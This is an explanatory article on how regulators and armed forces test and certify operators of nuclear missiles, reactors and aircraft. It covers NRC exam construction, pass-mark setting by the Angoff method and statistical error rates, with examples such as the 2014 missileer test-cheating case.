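# Testing and certifying the people who operate nuclear weapons, reactors and other dangerous systems

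## What operator certification is and who must hold it

Operator certification is a formal decision that a named person may perform a defined duty on a dangerous system. An operator is someone who directly controls the system or supervises it while it runs. Armed forces, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities all certify operators. A certification from a government regulator is called a licence, and withdrawing a certification, temporarily or permanently, is called decertification.

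The permission is usually narrow. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses both civilian reactors and their operators, sets the rules for operators in *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*. A licence covers only the facility for which the NRC issued it and only the controls it lists. It expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the plant's employment or the plant no longer needs the person licensed. A holder who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour shifts) in a calendar quarter must complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before taking the controls again.

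### Four operators and who certifies them

Missileers are US Air Force officers who operate land-based nuclear missiles from underground launch centres. A crew of two monitors ten missiles, safeguards the launch codes and turns the launch keys on a valid order. The Air Force trains, tests and certifies missileers itself. NPR (2014) reported that missileers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base keep 150 missiles ready and take three tests a month on the weapons and the codes, each with a pass mark of 90 percent. A launch normally requires two crews to agree, so one confused officer is unlikely to start a war. Smaller errors, such as a misread order, a mishandled code or an unreported fault, are more likely and can still be very serious with these weapons.

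Naval reactor watchstanders are sailors who take turns on duty at the stations of a ship's reactor plant. A mistake can shut the reactor down and leave a submerged submarine without propulsion, and a bad enough one can damage the reactor core a few metres from the crew. Naval Reactors, the government office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, certifies watchstanders; the NRC has no authority over them. *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) describes a Naval Reactors training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where two converted submarines serve as training reactors, with about 150 watchstanders and 11 watch stations. The school's staff must also qualify on the reactor, partly by written exam, before they may operate it and teach on it.

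Civilian reactor operators work in the control rooms of power plants and research reactors. The NRC requires an operator's licence for anyone who manipulates the controls, which it defines as the mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away). A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other licensed operators, and anyone who directs them needs one, even if they never work the controls themselves. Trainees may work the controls without a licence, but only under the direction and in the presence of a licence holder. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the standard example of what operator error can do, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

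Airline pilots get their licences from a national aviation authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration. They fly the aircraft, monitor the automation that flies it for much of the trip, and take over when something fails. An error can kill everyone on board and people on the ground. A pilot of large airliners also needs a separate rating for each type of aircraft, for much the same reason that a reactor operator's licence covers only one plant.

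### Three questions, three kinds of evidence

Certifiers must determine whether each operator knows the job, can do it under stress, and can be trusted with it.

Knowledge is the easiest to test, because an examiner can ask many questions with little effort. The NRC's written exam for operators samples from 14 topics, including reactor theory, emergency systems, radiation monitoring and operating procedures. The exam for senior operators adds seven more, including how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure.

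To find out whether someone can do the job, an examiner has to watch them do it. The NRC's operating test consists of a walk through the plant and a session that usually takes place in a control-room simulator. It samples from 13 kinds of task. Candidates read and respond to alarms, run the emergency cooling, and work the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. One of the 13 is the ability to function as part of the control-room team, which would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions. *Commendable Effort*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors the NRC, similarly assigns knowledge of technology and regulatory requirements to the written exam, and evaluating plant conditions and carrying out the response to the simulator. Because watching people takes time, an examiner who can ask a hundred questions in a morning can run only a few emergencies,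 so the sample of performance is always small.

Certifying bodies also judge whether a person can be trusted on an ordinary night shift with no examiner in the room. An exam can't show this, so they collect evidence over months and years from medical examinations, drug and alcohol tests, criminal records and the observations of colleagues. An NRC licence holder must see a physician every two years, take part in the plant's drug and alcohol testing, and report a felony conviction within 30 days. The US Defense Department runs the Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing its prescriptive security and fitness-for-duty requirements with performance-based ones.

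Good evidence on one question barely helps answer the other two. The NRC judges even its two exams separately. An applicant who passes only one may ask not to repeat it, and the agency decides whether to agree. High scores also don't show that someone can be trusted, since the missileers whom the Air Force caught sharing test answers in 2014 had excellent ones.

The NRC may waive some or all of the testing for an applicant with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. It must first find that the applicant performed competently and safely there and has learned the new plant's procedures, and it may accept an employer's certificate as proof.

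### What a test result is worth

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. The conclusion here is that the person can do the job safely, so an exam on the history of the reactor would have almost no validity, however carefully the examiners graded it. The reliability of a test is the degree to which a person would get the same result on another version of it. In the Defense Department's programme, reliability refers instead to the person. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. The pass mark is the lowest passing score.

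Put a pass mark on an imperfect test and four outcomes are possible:

| | Can do the job safely | Cannot do the job safely |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | Correct pass | False pass: an unsafe person takes the controls |
| **Fails** | False fail: the employer loses a capable operator, at least for a while | Correct fail |

These errors can be large. Suppose missileers, whose pass mark is 90 percent, take a test of 30 questions drawn at random from a large bank, so they need 27 right answers to pass. If a competent officer is one who could answer at least 90 percent of the whole bank, an officer who knows 93 percent is competent but will fail about 15 percent of the time because of an unlucky draw. An officer who knows 85 percent isn't competent but will pass about 32 percent of the time.

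A stricter pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the examiners require 28 right answers, the weaker officer's chance of passing falls from 32 to 15 percent, but the better officer's chance of failing rises from 15 to 35 percent. Adding questions reduces both errors. On a test of 100 questions with the pass mark back at 90 percent, the better officer fails about 9 percent of the time and the weaker one passes about 10 percent of the time. A longer test is more reliable, but it doesn't make up for a question bank that contains the wrong questions.

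Failing a capable candidate and passing an incapable one harm different people. In the spring of 2011, ten candidates took the NRC's senior operator exams at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their class had begun preparing nearly two years earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, so failing a capable candidate would have wasted a great deal of work. A candidate who is denied a license may reapply after two months, then six months after a second denial, and two years after each later one. Each false fail also leaves an immediate gap in the employer's shift roster. A false pass fills that gap, but the people it puts at risk are mostly outside the plant and have no way of knowing about it.

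### Why nobody can simply count accidents

For most of these jobs, accident records can't show whether an operator is competent, because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose a good reactor operator's mistakes would cause a serious accident once in 10,000 years of service, and a bad operator's ten times as often. (The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them.) Over a six-year licence, the good operator would have a 0.06 percent chance of causing an accident and the bad one a 0.6 percent chance, so about 994 out of 1,000 bad operators would finish with a clean record. There is even less evidence for nuclear weapons, since no missileer has ever launched one in war.

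An accident also usually has several causes, such as a stuck valve, a misleading instrument and a tired crew, and investigators can take years to work out how much the operator contributed. And a certifying body has to decide before it lets the person operate the controls, when there is no record to consult.

Tests therefore have to stand in for the outcome people care about, but certification also draws on operating experience. The NRC bases exam content partly on Licensee Event Reports, in which plants describe things that went wrong. These events are far more common than accidents. Anyone renewing a licence must also show that they have done the job competently and safely so far, though a certificate from their employer may be enough.

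Nobody can properly check certification tests against results on the job. An airline could in principle study whether pilots with higher scores crash less often, but crashes are so rare that it would need data from an enormous number of flights. The case for a test's validity therefore rests mainly on whether its questions and scenarios are a fair sample of what the job demands.

### Who may examine

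The employer knows the job best, but it also most needs the candidate to pass, because it has paid for the training and has a shift to fill. Its instructors may look bad if their class fails, and if they also write the exam, they can end up teaching the questions, even without bad intent.

In American civilian practice, the employer still plays a large part. A power plant may write both the written exam and the operating test for its own candidates, and may also run and grade the written exam. It must follow the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, keep the material secure, and get the agency's approval of every exam before use. Only NRC examiners may grade the operating test. The agency also measures the quality of the plant's drafts. In one worked example in the standards, reviewers reject 4 of 15 single tasks and 3 of 33 simulator events, which makes 14.6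 percent of the operating test unsatisfactory. The NRC will take over all of the plant's exam work if the plant asks, and may also insist on doing so.

Aviation authorities also delegate some of their testing. In the United States, check pilots conduct many of the recurring checks on airline pilots. They work for the airline and have the authority's approval to examine their colleagues.

The main argument for having the regulator examine operators is that it has no shifts to staff, and so no staffing reason to pass a weak candidate. But the regulator is also less involved in the daily work. The NRC relies on each plant for the job analysis, manuals and procedures from which exam questions are drawn, and its examiners can get out of practice. When the NRC first let plants write entire exams, it committed to continue writing at least four a year itself, partly to keep its examiners proficient.

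Governments also sometimes want regulators to issue licences faster. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to modernise its rules and speed up licensing. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) and *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) describe the revision of Part 55 as part of that work, and the latter gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff as one of the aims. The NRC also has guidance for its reviewers on applicants who want to replace the standard exam methods with their own.

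The NRC is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". He was describing the whole agency, and his comment doesn't show that operator exams have become easier. But an outside examiner's independence depends on its staffing and instructions.

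The armed forces can't easily bring in an outsider, so they tend to separate teaching from testing inside the organisation. An Air Force missile wing has separate evaluators and instructors, so instructors aren't tempted to grade their own teaching. But both groups still serve under the same commanders, who have reasons to like high scores. The Air Force also used the scores to sort officers for promotion. Daniel Sharp, a lieutenant at F.E. Warren, told NPR that anyone who scored 90, a bare pass, was treated as "a D student". Officers in that position have a strong reason to want a perfect score and little reason to care how they get it.

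Naval Reactors concentrates the functions even more. One office sets the standard, trains the watchstanders, certifies them, and investigates when something goes wrong. When the Charleston allegations came out, its director, Admiral John Richardson, said, "This is mine to investigate and to correct." Garamone reasonably reported this as the admiral taking full responsibility, but it also meant that the head of the programme that had given the exam was investigating it.

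## Building a written exam from the job

No written exam can cover a whole job, so exam writers need a list of what the job requires, called a task analysis, and a fair way to sample from it. For power reactors, the NRC publishes catalogues based on such analyses, each for a particular type of reactor. Every entry states one thing an operator must know or be able to do.

The NRC has applied the twelfth and current revision of its examination standards to exams scheduled since 17 March 2022. The operator exam has 75 questions. The senior operator exam has 100, with 75 at the operator level and 25 on duties that only senior operators have. Every question is multiple-choice with four options and is worth one point. Exam authors call a question an item and a stored set of questions an item bank.

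### Drawing the topics

An exam starts with an outline listing the catalogue entries it will test, with one question for each. The NRC's regional office prepares the outline, which the plant may request up to 18 months before the exam. Each entry has two importance ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, one for operators and one for senior operators. The office normally skips entries rated below 2.5 but may include one that matters at that particular plant.

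The number of items for each part of the job is fixed, and it is the same for all the reactor types that the standards cover:

| Part of the job | Operator items | Additional senior operator items |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| Plant-wide duties, such as radiation control | 6 | 7 |
| Reactor theory and thermodynamics | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

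The regional office picks the entries within each part at random. The NRC describes one way to do it, drawing numbered tokens from a container, though a random number generator works as well. Suppose a group of 23 plant systems has to supply 26 items. The examiner takes every system once, then draws three tokens to decide which systems get a second item. For each item, the examiner then draws the kind of knowledge, such as how the system connects to others or what to do when it fails, and finally the specific entry.

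This matters because the plant usually writes the items. If it also picked the topics, it could pick the ones it had taught well. The plant may ask the NRC to remove entries that don't apply to its equipment, but it must give a reason for each one, and not having covered the topic in training isn't an acceptable reason. If an author can't write a sound item for an entry, the chief examiner (the NRC examiner in charge of that exam) draws a replacement at random, and the author records why the first entry didn't work. Candidates can therefore face questions on topics their course left out. The NRC intends this, because it uses the exam to check the plant's training programme as well as the candidates. An exam that followed the course wouldn't reveal what the course had left out.

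Until 2022, applicants took a separate exam on reactor theory and thermodynamics, the Generic Fundamentals Examination. The NRC replaced it with the six theory items in each plant's own exam, three on each subject. Six items are a very small sample of the theory, and there is no minimum score for them. The pass mark for the whole exam is 80 percent, so a candidate who got all six wrong and everything else right would pass with 92 percent. But many of the other items also require some theory. For example, someone who doesn't understand when water boils will have trouble with many of the questions about emergencies.

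### Reusing old items

An author may take up to 75 percent of the items from existing banks, or 56 of the 75 operator items and 19 of the 25 senior ones. A bank includes any question that has appeared on a plant's training exams, and questions from NRC exams at other plants. At least 10 items on a full senior exam must be new, 8 of them in the operator part. The rest are bank items that the author has changed enough that a candidate wouldn't recognise them. Changing the unit number or the power level isn't enough if it makes no difference to the answer. It would be enough, for example, to change a relevant condition and one of the wrong answers, or to change the conditions so that a wrong answer becomes right.

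The limit of 75 percent is generous. A candidate who had memorised the answer to every bank item and knew nothing else would get 56 items right and need 4 of the remaining 19 to pass. By guessing at random on those 19, they would pass about 74 percent of the time.

Memorising the banks would be an enormous task and would teach a candidate a lot about reactors, but the candidate wouldn't need to memorise them all if the plant's exam author kept reusing the same few hundred questions. The NRC used to restrict the reuse of questions from training quizzes and from the plant's last two licensing exams. It has dropped those restrictions, according to its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a set of answers to questions from plants. Plants must still keep the exam from becoming predictable. If several bank questions fit an entry, the author normally has to pick one at random.

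Reusing items also has advantages. An old item has already been reviewed, and candidates' answers may have exposed its flaws. A new item might have a second right answer that nobody notices until a candidate points it out.

### How hard an item should be

The NRC sorts exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. The lowest level is recall of a fact, such as a definition or the pressure at which a pump starts. The two higher levels are comprehension, such as understanding how two systems affect each other, and analysis, where the candidate has to combine several facts to predict an event or solve a problem. Between 50 and 60 percent of the operator questions and at least half of the senior operator questions must be at the two higher levels.

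The NRC also wants most items to be ones that 70 to 90 percent of candidates will get right, with an average around 80. The range matters because the average would still be 80 if everyone could answer half of the items and only 60 percent of candidates could answer the other half. Examiners would learn nothing from the easy half, and the hard half would be unfair to people who know the job.

One class is too small to measure an item's difficulty accurately. Suppose ten candidates take an exam, as at Vogtle in 2011, and one item is exactly as hard as the NRC wants, so each candidate has an 80 percent chance of getting it right. By luck, the number of right answers could easily be anything from six to ten, so an ideal item could look much too hard or so easy that it is useless. Exam authors therefore have to rely mainly on judgement. They tend to underestimate how hard questions in their own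 speciality are, so the NRC trusts the reviewers' estimates more than the author's.

One way the NRC checks an item's difficulty is to ask whether someone could do the job safely without being able to answer it. If so, the item may test the wrong thing, be badly worded, or demand more understanding than the job does.

### A weak item and a better one

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, a tank called the pressuriser keeps the cooling water under enough pressure that it doesn't boil. Operators normally use the water level in this tank to judge how much water is in the whole cooling system. A valve at the top of the tank can stick open and let coolant escape. This kind of accident is on the NRC's list of events for the exam.

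Here is an illustrative catalogue entry for it: "Ability to interpret coolant level, temperature and pressure after a relief valve sticks open, and decide whether to reduce emergency cooling." A weak item for this entry might be:

*At what pressure do the emergency cooling pumps start automatically?*

- A. 15 pounds per square inch
- B. 1,800 pounds per square inch
- C. 3,500 pounds per square inch
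- D. 10,000 pounds per square inch

The answer is B. The item is about emergency cooling and has a single correct answer, but it tests only recall, and barely tests that because the wrong answers are so poor. The reactor normally runs at about 2,250 pounds per square inch, and the pumps start when pressure falls, so C and D are impossible. Option A is ordinary air pressure. Anyone who knows the normal operating pressure can find the answer by elimination. Better numbers (say 1,600, 1,700, 1,800 and 1,900) would make the item much harder, but it would still test only memory, and a candidate could answer it correctly and then make the wrong decision in the accident.

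A better item describes a situation and asks for the decision:

*A relief valve on the pressuriser has stuck open, and the emergency cooling pumps are running at full flow. Coolant pressure is 1,000 pounds per square inch and falling slowly. The water leaving the core is at 545 °F. The pressuriser level is 95 percent and rising. What should the operator do with the emergency cooling flow?*

- A. Reduce it, because the high level shows that the system is full.
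- B. Reduce it, because more water would push the pressure over its limit.
- C. Keep it at full, because the coolant has reached its boiling point.
- D. Keep it at full, because the relief valve has not closed yet.

The answer is C. At this pressure, water boils at about 545 °F, which candidates can look up in the steam tables provided in the exam room. When coolant boils, steam elsewhere in the system can push water up into the pressuriser, so the level there can be high while the core is running out of water. Boiling is first mentioned in the options, and candidates aren't told whether it has started. They have to notice that temperature matters more than level here, then check the temperature against the boiling point.

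The wrong answers are also much better, because each one is a mistake a real operator might make. Option A is the mistake the operators at Three Mile Island made. Option B reflects a sensible worry about overfilling, but pressure is low and still falling. Option D gives the right action for the wrong reason, and an operator who believed that reason might cut the flow as soon as the valve closed, even if the coolant was still boiling. The four options are about the same length and two of them recommend each action, so a candidate who is good at taking tests can't guess the answer from the format. The NRC recommends combining a choice between two actions with a reason, and encourages authors to use common misconceptions as wrong answers.

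Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of competent candidates and 90 percent of incompetent ones get the first item right, and that the figures for the second are 85 and 45 percent. A right answer to the first item raises the odds that a candidate is competent by only about 6 percent, while a right answer to the second nearly doubles them. Examiners could easily learn less from forty items like the first than from five like the second.

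Even the second item is limited, because the candidate has several quiet minutes to think and is given only the four readings that matter out of the hundreds in a control room. A simulator is needed to test whether the same person would look at the right readings with alarms sounding.

The 25 senior items also have to test something that an ordinary operator wouldn't be expected to know. The NRC gives an example from a plant's rules for its spent fuel pool. If the water level drops below the limit, the rules require staff to stop moving fuel immediately. But the document explaining the reasons for the rules allows them to finish moving a fuel assembly to a safe position first. An operator who only knew the rule might leave the assembly hanging from the crane. A good senior item would describe that situation and ask what to do next.

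### From draft to licence

For each question, the author must cite a technical source and explain why the answer is right and why each wrong answer is plausible but wrong. This makes bad questions easier to find, because a wrong answer probably needs replacing if the author can't explain why someone would choose it. A plant supervisor who didn't write the exam then reviews it question by question. The NRC doesn't certify plants' exam authors, though it has considered doing so.

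The plant can send the NRC up to ten items early for comment. Once the agency has the complete draft, it aims to finish its review within 25 days. Plants can also split the work with the NRC, so that one prepares the written exam and the other the operating test.

The plant usually gives the written exam itself. Candidates have six hours for the operator exam and nine for the full senior exam, but the NRC wants the exams to be short enough to finish and check in about four hours and six hours. The extra time should keep candidates from failing just because they read slowly. A proctor watches the room throughout. If a candidate asks what a question means, the proctor may clarify it without hinting at the answer, but must give the same clarification to everyone in the room. The proctor must also keep a record of what candidates asked.

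These records are useful after the exam, because an item that confused half the class may be faulty. Candidates and the plant can both propose that the NRC delete an item, accept a second answer or change the answer key. The plant benefits when the NRC deletes items that its candidates missed, so the NRC requires a technical reference to support any change. The outline includes at least two entries for each kind of knowledge about systems and emergencies, so that the exam still covers the job if the NRC deletes a few items.

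The plant grades the exam and one of its managers confirms the results, but the scores are preliminary until the NRC has reviewed them. Candidates get the official result about 30 days after the exams end. A candidate denied a licence can ask the NRC's staff for an informal review.

### What the 2024 audit found

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) concluded that the agency's oversight of this process was effective, efficient and reliable. It also approved of the decision to drop the separate fundamentals exam, because the change saved money, made scheduling easier and let plants write theory questions closer to the job.

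The auditors did find some gaps in the written standards. When a regional office isn't sure how to apply a rule, it sends a formal query to headquarters. The auditors read 15 of these queries from 2023 and found that 4 exposed a problem in the standards or in the application form:

- The twelfth revision had dropped earlier guidance on how applicants show that they have successfully operated the controls.
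- Staff lacked guidance on renewing a licence when the holder had an accepted reason for not meeting a requirement.
- The guidance on excusing applicants from parts of the exam might not be enough for staff to make consistent decisions.
- Neither the standards nor the form explained how to submit corrected information.

These problems are administrative and don't concern exam content, but they could cause delays or lead regions to treat similar applicants differently. The NRC Office of the Inspector General made one recommendation, to find the gaps and fix them in future revisions.

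The audit is weaker evidence about the exams. The auditors interviewed NRC staff, plant representatives and an industry group, and visited one region during a week when examiners were trying out exam material. They didn't investigate whether people who passed did the job better than people who nearly passed, and they probably couldn't have, because there were so few serious errors to count. Their conclusion that the oversight is effective mostly means that the NRC follows a sensible procedure.

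The agency agreed with the recommendation in October 2024 but saw no urgent need to act on it. Its staff argued that revising the standards is expensive for both the NRC and the plants, that the gaps weren't affecting safety decisions, and that headquarters could deal with individual cases as they came up. They also wanted to wait for their own review of the twelfth revision to finish, expected by the end of 2027. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recorded that by April 2025 the NRC had published useful information from the queries and made one small change to the form's instructions. The NRC had decided against adding a box for corrected applications. The target date for a draft of the revised standards is 30 June 2028, nearly four years after the audit. That delay seems reasonable for such small gaps.

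### When the reactor is new

The existing catalogues describe large reactors cooled by ordinary water. They are much less useful for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt, which may have no pressuriser or emergency cooling pumps and may need its operators to do very little in an accident. Many of these designs have never had operators, so there is nobody to observe for a task analysis.

Part 53 is the NRC's new set of rules for commercial reactors of any design. Its exam rule, *Training, examination, and proficiency program* in the Code of Federal Regulations, was in force in August 2026. Each plant must set up its own "valid and reliable" exam programme that tests a representative sample of what operators need to know and do. The NRC must approve the programme before the plant can use it. For operators with individual licences, the plant must also submit every prepared exam for approval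 and send the NRC the graded results. The NRC can give the exam itself or let the plant do it. Unlike the older rules, the new rule doesn't require NRC examiners to grade the operating test.

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), published in March as interim guidance, explains how the agency's reviewers should judge these programmes. Reviewers can also use it when the developer of a new design applies under the older rules and asks for exemptions from the standard exam.

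Without a catalogue, the plant has to make its own list. It begins with a task analysis based on the design of the plant and its control room. It then adds the backup equipment that operators may need if the main safety systems fail, and the physics and chemistry behind the design. Experts can then rate each task for importance, difficulty, frequency and risk. The NRC's catalogues include similar ratings for importance. If the plant leaves out tasks below some cut-off, it has to justify the cut-off and list the tasks it left out.

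Next, the plant decides how to test each item on the list. It doesn't have to use the NRC's standard methods, but a specialist in training design, workplace psychology or human factors (the study of how people use equipment) must judge whether each method suits what it is meant to measure. Seven subjects, including reactor theory, emergency operations and radiation safety, must appear unless the plant can justify leaving one out. If operating a very simple reactor takes so few skills that every exam could test them all, the plant must explain how it will keep the exam from becoming predictable.

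The plant must also show that the exam works. The most accurate way would be to test a group of applicants, hire all of them whatever their scores, and see who does the job badly. The NRC rules this out because it would put unsafe people in the control room. The alternative is to compare working operators' scores with their job performance. But these operators have already passed, so their scores will be close together, and the test will tend to look less useful than it is.

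A plant will also have very few operators to compare. The NRC notes that correlations above 0.3 between test scores and job performance are uncommon. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If a plant with 12 operators found a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75, so the plant couldn't tell an excellent exam from one that gave worse operators higher scores. The NRC accepts this and lets plants treat such comparisons as a long-term goal while they collect data. In the meantime, the plant relies on experts' judgement that the exam matches the job.

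### Operators without individual licences

Part 53 also creates a class of generally licensed reactor operators for plants whose designs don't depend on operator action to keep the public safe in an accident. The NRC grants a general licence by regulation to everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators don't apply for individual licences.

The NRC still approves the exam programme for generally licensed operators, and the same rules against compromising an exam apply. The plant must also give enough notice for an NRC representative to attend. But the NRC's guidance provides for advance approval of each exam, and for procedures to issue licences and review denials, only for individually licensed operators. The task list for generally licensed operators must still cover many of a senior operator's duties, such as choosing procedures in an emergency and applying the plant's operating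 limits.

### For and against tailored exams

The best argument for tailored exams is validity, because they test the skills that the job requires. Preparing for questions about pumps that the reactor doesn't have would take time away from learning those skills. Under the older rules, each developer would also have to request exemptions from a long list of requirements, and the NRC would have to consider each request separately. A shorter exam is appropriate if a reactor needs less from its operators, and the NRC expects many of the new programmes to be smaller for this reason.

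The main argument against them is that they give the company too much control. Under the older system, a plant may write the items, but the NRC publishes the catalogue and draws the topics. Under Part 53, the same company can design the reactor, decide what its operators need to know, choose the methods and write the exam. It also has a financial interest in concluding that operators have little to do, because a simpler job means less training and a smaller staff. If the designers have overlooked a way for the reactor to fail, it will probably be missing from the task analysis and the exam too. Decades of incident reports can reveal this kind of mistake in an older type of reactor, but a new design has no such record.

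The NRC has tried to deal with this by requiring the task list to include what operators should do to back up automatic safety systems, so a company can't leave out a subject just because a machine normally handles it. The list of excluded tasks also gives reviewers something specific to challenge. But the reviewers will be judging a design that the company knows much better than they do.

The NRC can let plants tailor their exams without checking them any less. It has mostly done this for individually licensed operators, whose plants design the exams but need the NRC to approve each one before use. This seems like a good compromise. The general licence is harder to defend, because it removes that check at the plants where the exam depends most on the company's claim that the operators won't be needed. A poor exam will do little harm unless that claim is false, in which case operators will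 have to handle an emergency that nobody tested them on.

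## Setting the pass mark and the interval between tests

No pass mark exactly separates safe operators from unsafe ones, and a candidate who gets 79 percent knows almost as much as one who gets 80. But a badly chosen mark can make a good exam less valid. HumRRO (2019), an American research organisation that designs employment tests, notes that a test's validity ultimately depends on the accuracy of its pass mark.

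Certifying bodies usually justify the pass mark as the score that a barely competent operator, who knows just enough to do the job safely, should get. The alternative is to compare candidates with one another, which the NRC rules out for operator licensing in its 2026 guidance on exams for new reactors. If the mark were set one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the class average, about 84 percent of a typical class would fail, even if they were all excellent. The best few people in an incompetent class would still pass.

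### The Angoff method

In 1971 William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described a way to estimate what a barely competent operator would score. A panel of people who know the job goes through the exam, and each member estimates the chance that such an operator would answer each item correctly. It can help to picture 100 such operators and ask how many would get the item right.

The judges must first agree on the kind of person they are picturing, since one might imagine a nervous trainee and another a mediocre operator with ten years' experience. HumRRO recommends choosing judges who are very experienced and currently do the job. The judges discuss the items and look at impact data, which show how many candidates would pass at a given mark. Each judge then makes a final rating alone. An analyst then calculates the mark and recommends it to the body that sets policy.

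Suppose three judges rate five items from a reactor exam. These are their invented final ratings, in percent:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the alarm for low coolant flow | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| 2. Recall when emergency cooling starts | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 3. Decide whether to reduce emergency cooling | 80 | 65 | 80 | 75 |
| 4. Predict what fails when one power supply is lost | 60 | 45 | 60 | 55 |
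| 5. Find the time limit for repairing a backup pump | 85 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 78 | 67 | 77 | 74 |

The pass mark is 74 percent, the average of all 15 ratings. The barely competent operator would get 3.7 of these five items right on average, so a candidate would need four to pass. On a 75-question exam with similar ratings, a candidate would need 56.

The discussion can correct simple mistakes. Say Judge B first rated item 3 at 35 percent because the judge had forgotten that candidates may use steam tables, then raised the rating to 65 when the others pointed this out. That change moved the pass mark from 72 to 74 percent. The other judges might also have questioned any rating below 25 percent, which is the chance of guessing the right answer from four options.

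Even after the discussion, the judges disagree. Judge B alone would have set the mark at 67 percent and Judge A at 78. With this much disagreement, the average of three judges has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so another equally qualified panel of three could easily have chosen 70 or 78. A panel of twelve would halve the standard error, but it wouldn't help if all twelve judges underestimated how hard the questions were, as many exam authors do. Their ratings would then be too high, and too many competent people would fail.

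Impact data can reveal this kind of bias. If a panel's mark would fail most of a well-trained class, the judges should review their ratings. But they may be tempted to lower the ratings until the pass rate seems acceptable, which would in effect set the mark by comparing candidates with one another.

The NRC's guidance describes Angoff's procedure, without naming him, and two alternatives. Judges can rate how important and relevant each item is, or they can consider which answers a barely qualified person would recognise as wrong. Someone who could rule out two of four options would have an even chance of guessing correctly from the other two. The guidance warns that judges may disagree under any of these methods.

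Other methods use the results of real candidates. The *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* from ICE, a membership body for certifiers, includes one called the contrasting groups method. Supervisors sort people into those who can do the job and those who can't, and an analyst looks for the score that best separates the two groups. This works well for an occupation with thousands of candidates, but a reactor plant might have only ten in a class. The plant also won't keep operators on shift who can't do the job, so it has no second group for comparison.

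### Fixing the mark first

For existing power reactors, the NRC instead fixes the overall pass mark at 80 percent and requires the exam writer to produce an exam on which a barely qualified applicant would score at least that much. In the example above, the writer could replace item 4, which the judges rated at 55 percent, with an item they would rate at 85. The barely qualified applicant would then score 80 percent on average.

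The NRC fixes the pass mark partly because every plant's exam is different, and partly for consistency and public confidence. A plant that set the mark at 72 percent for one class and 83 percent for the next would have to explain the difference, even if both marks were correct. A fixed mark also saves the expense of convening a panel to set the mark for an exam that ten people will take once.

The disadvantage of a fixed pass mark is that the author has to keep the exam's difficulty constant, even though a hard question can be the most useful one. Item 4, for example, might be the only one that tests whether a candidate understands how the plant's systems depend on each other. The author could keep it under the Angoff method, because the pass mark would allow for its difficulty, but with a fixed mark has to balance it with easier items or leave it out.

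The NRC's exams also seem easier than its target for item difficulty might imply. According to its examination standards, about 90 percent of candidates have historically scored 80 or above. If the average were 80 percent, about half would fail. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average is about 86. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a plant shouldn't send candidates to the exam until they are better than barely qualified. It does mean that the items should be hard enough for a barely qualified person to score about 80. Examiners can't check this directly, because they don't know which candidates are barely qualified.

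Comparing fixed pass marks requires comparing the questions too. The missileers' 90 percent could be more lenient than the NRC's 80 percent if the missileers' questions are easier. The Air Force officials who discussed the 90 percent mark publicly in 2014 didn't explain where it came from.

Under Part 53, the plant proposes its own passing criteria and the NRC approves them. Under the NRC's guidance, a plant needs no further justification for a mark of at least 80 percent but has to give reasons for a lower one. This is convenient, but it favours plants with easy questions. They can choose 80 without defending it, while a plant with demanding, realistic questions has to defend a carefully calculated mark of 74. Reviewers should consider the difficulty of the questions when they judge a mark of 80.

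### The missileer test in numbers

In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said that missileers took three tests a month. Each test had about 30 questions, and 27 right answers were enough to pass, but crews felt pressure to get all 30.

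Consider an officer who knows 95 percent of the material. If each question is a separate random draw from that material, the officer has a 95 percent chance of getting it right. The chance of a perfect score is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21 percent. The chance of exactly *k* right answers comes from the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(30, *k*) × 0.95^*k* × 0.05^(30 − *k*)

Here C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the officer gets right. The formula gives a chance of about 34 percent for 29 right answers, 26 percent for 28 and 13 percent for 27. Adding the chance of a perfect score brings the chance of passing to about 94 percent.

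An officer takes 36 of these tests a year. Here is what officers with different levels of knowledge could expect:

| Share of material known | Chance of passing one test | Chance of 30 out of 30 | Failures a year | Perfect scores a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 4% | 12.7 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 94% | 21% | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 98% | 99.7% | 55% | 0.1 | 19.6 |
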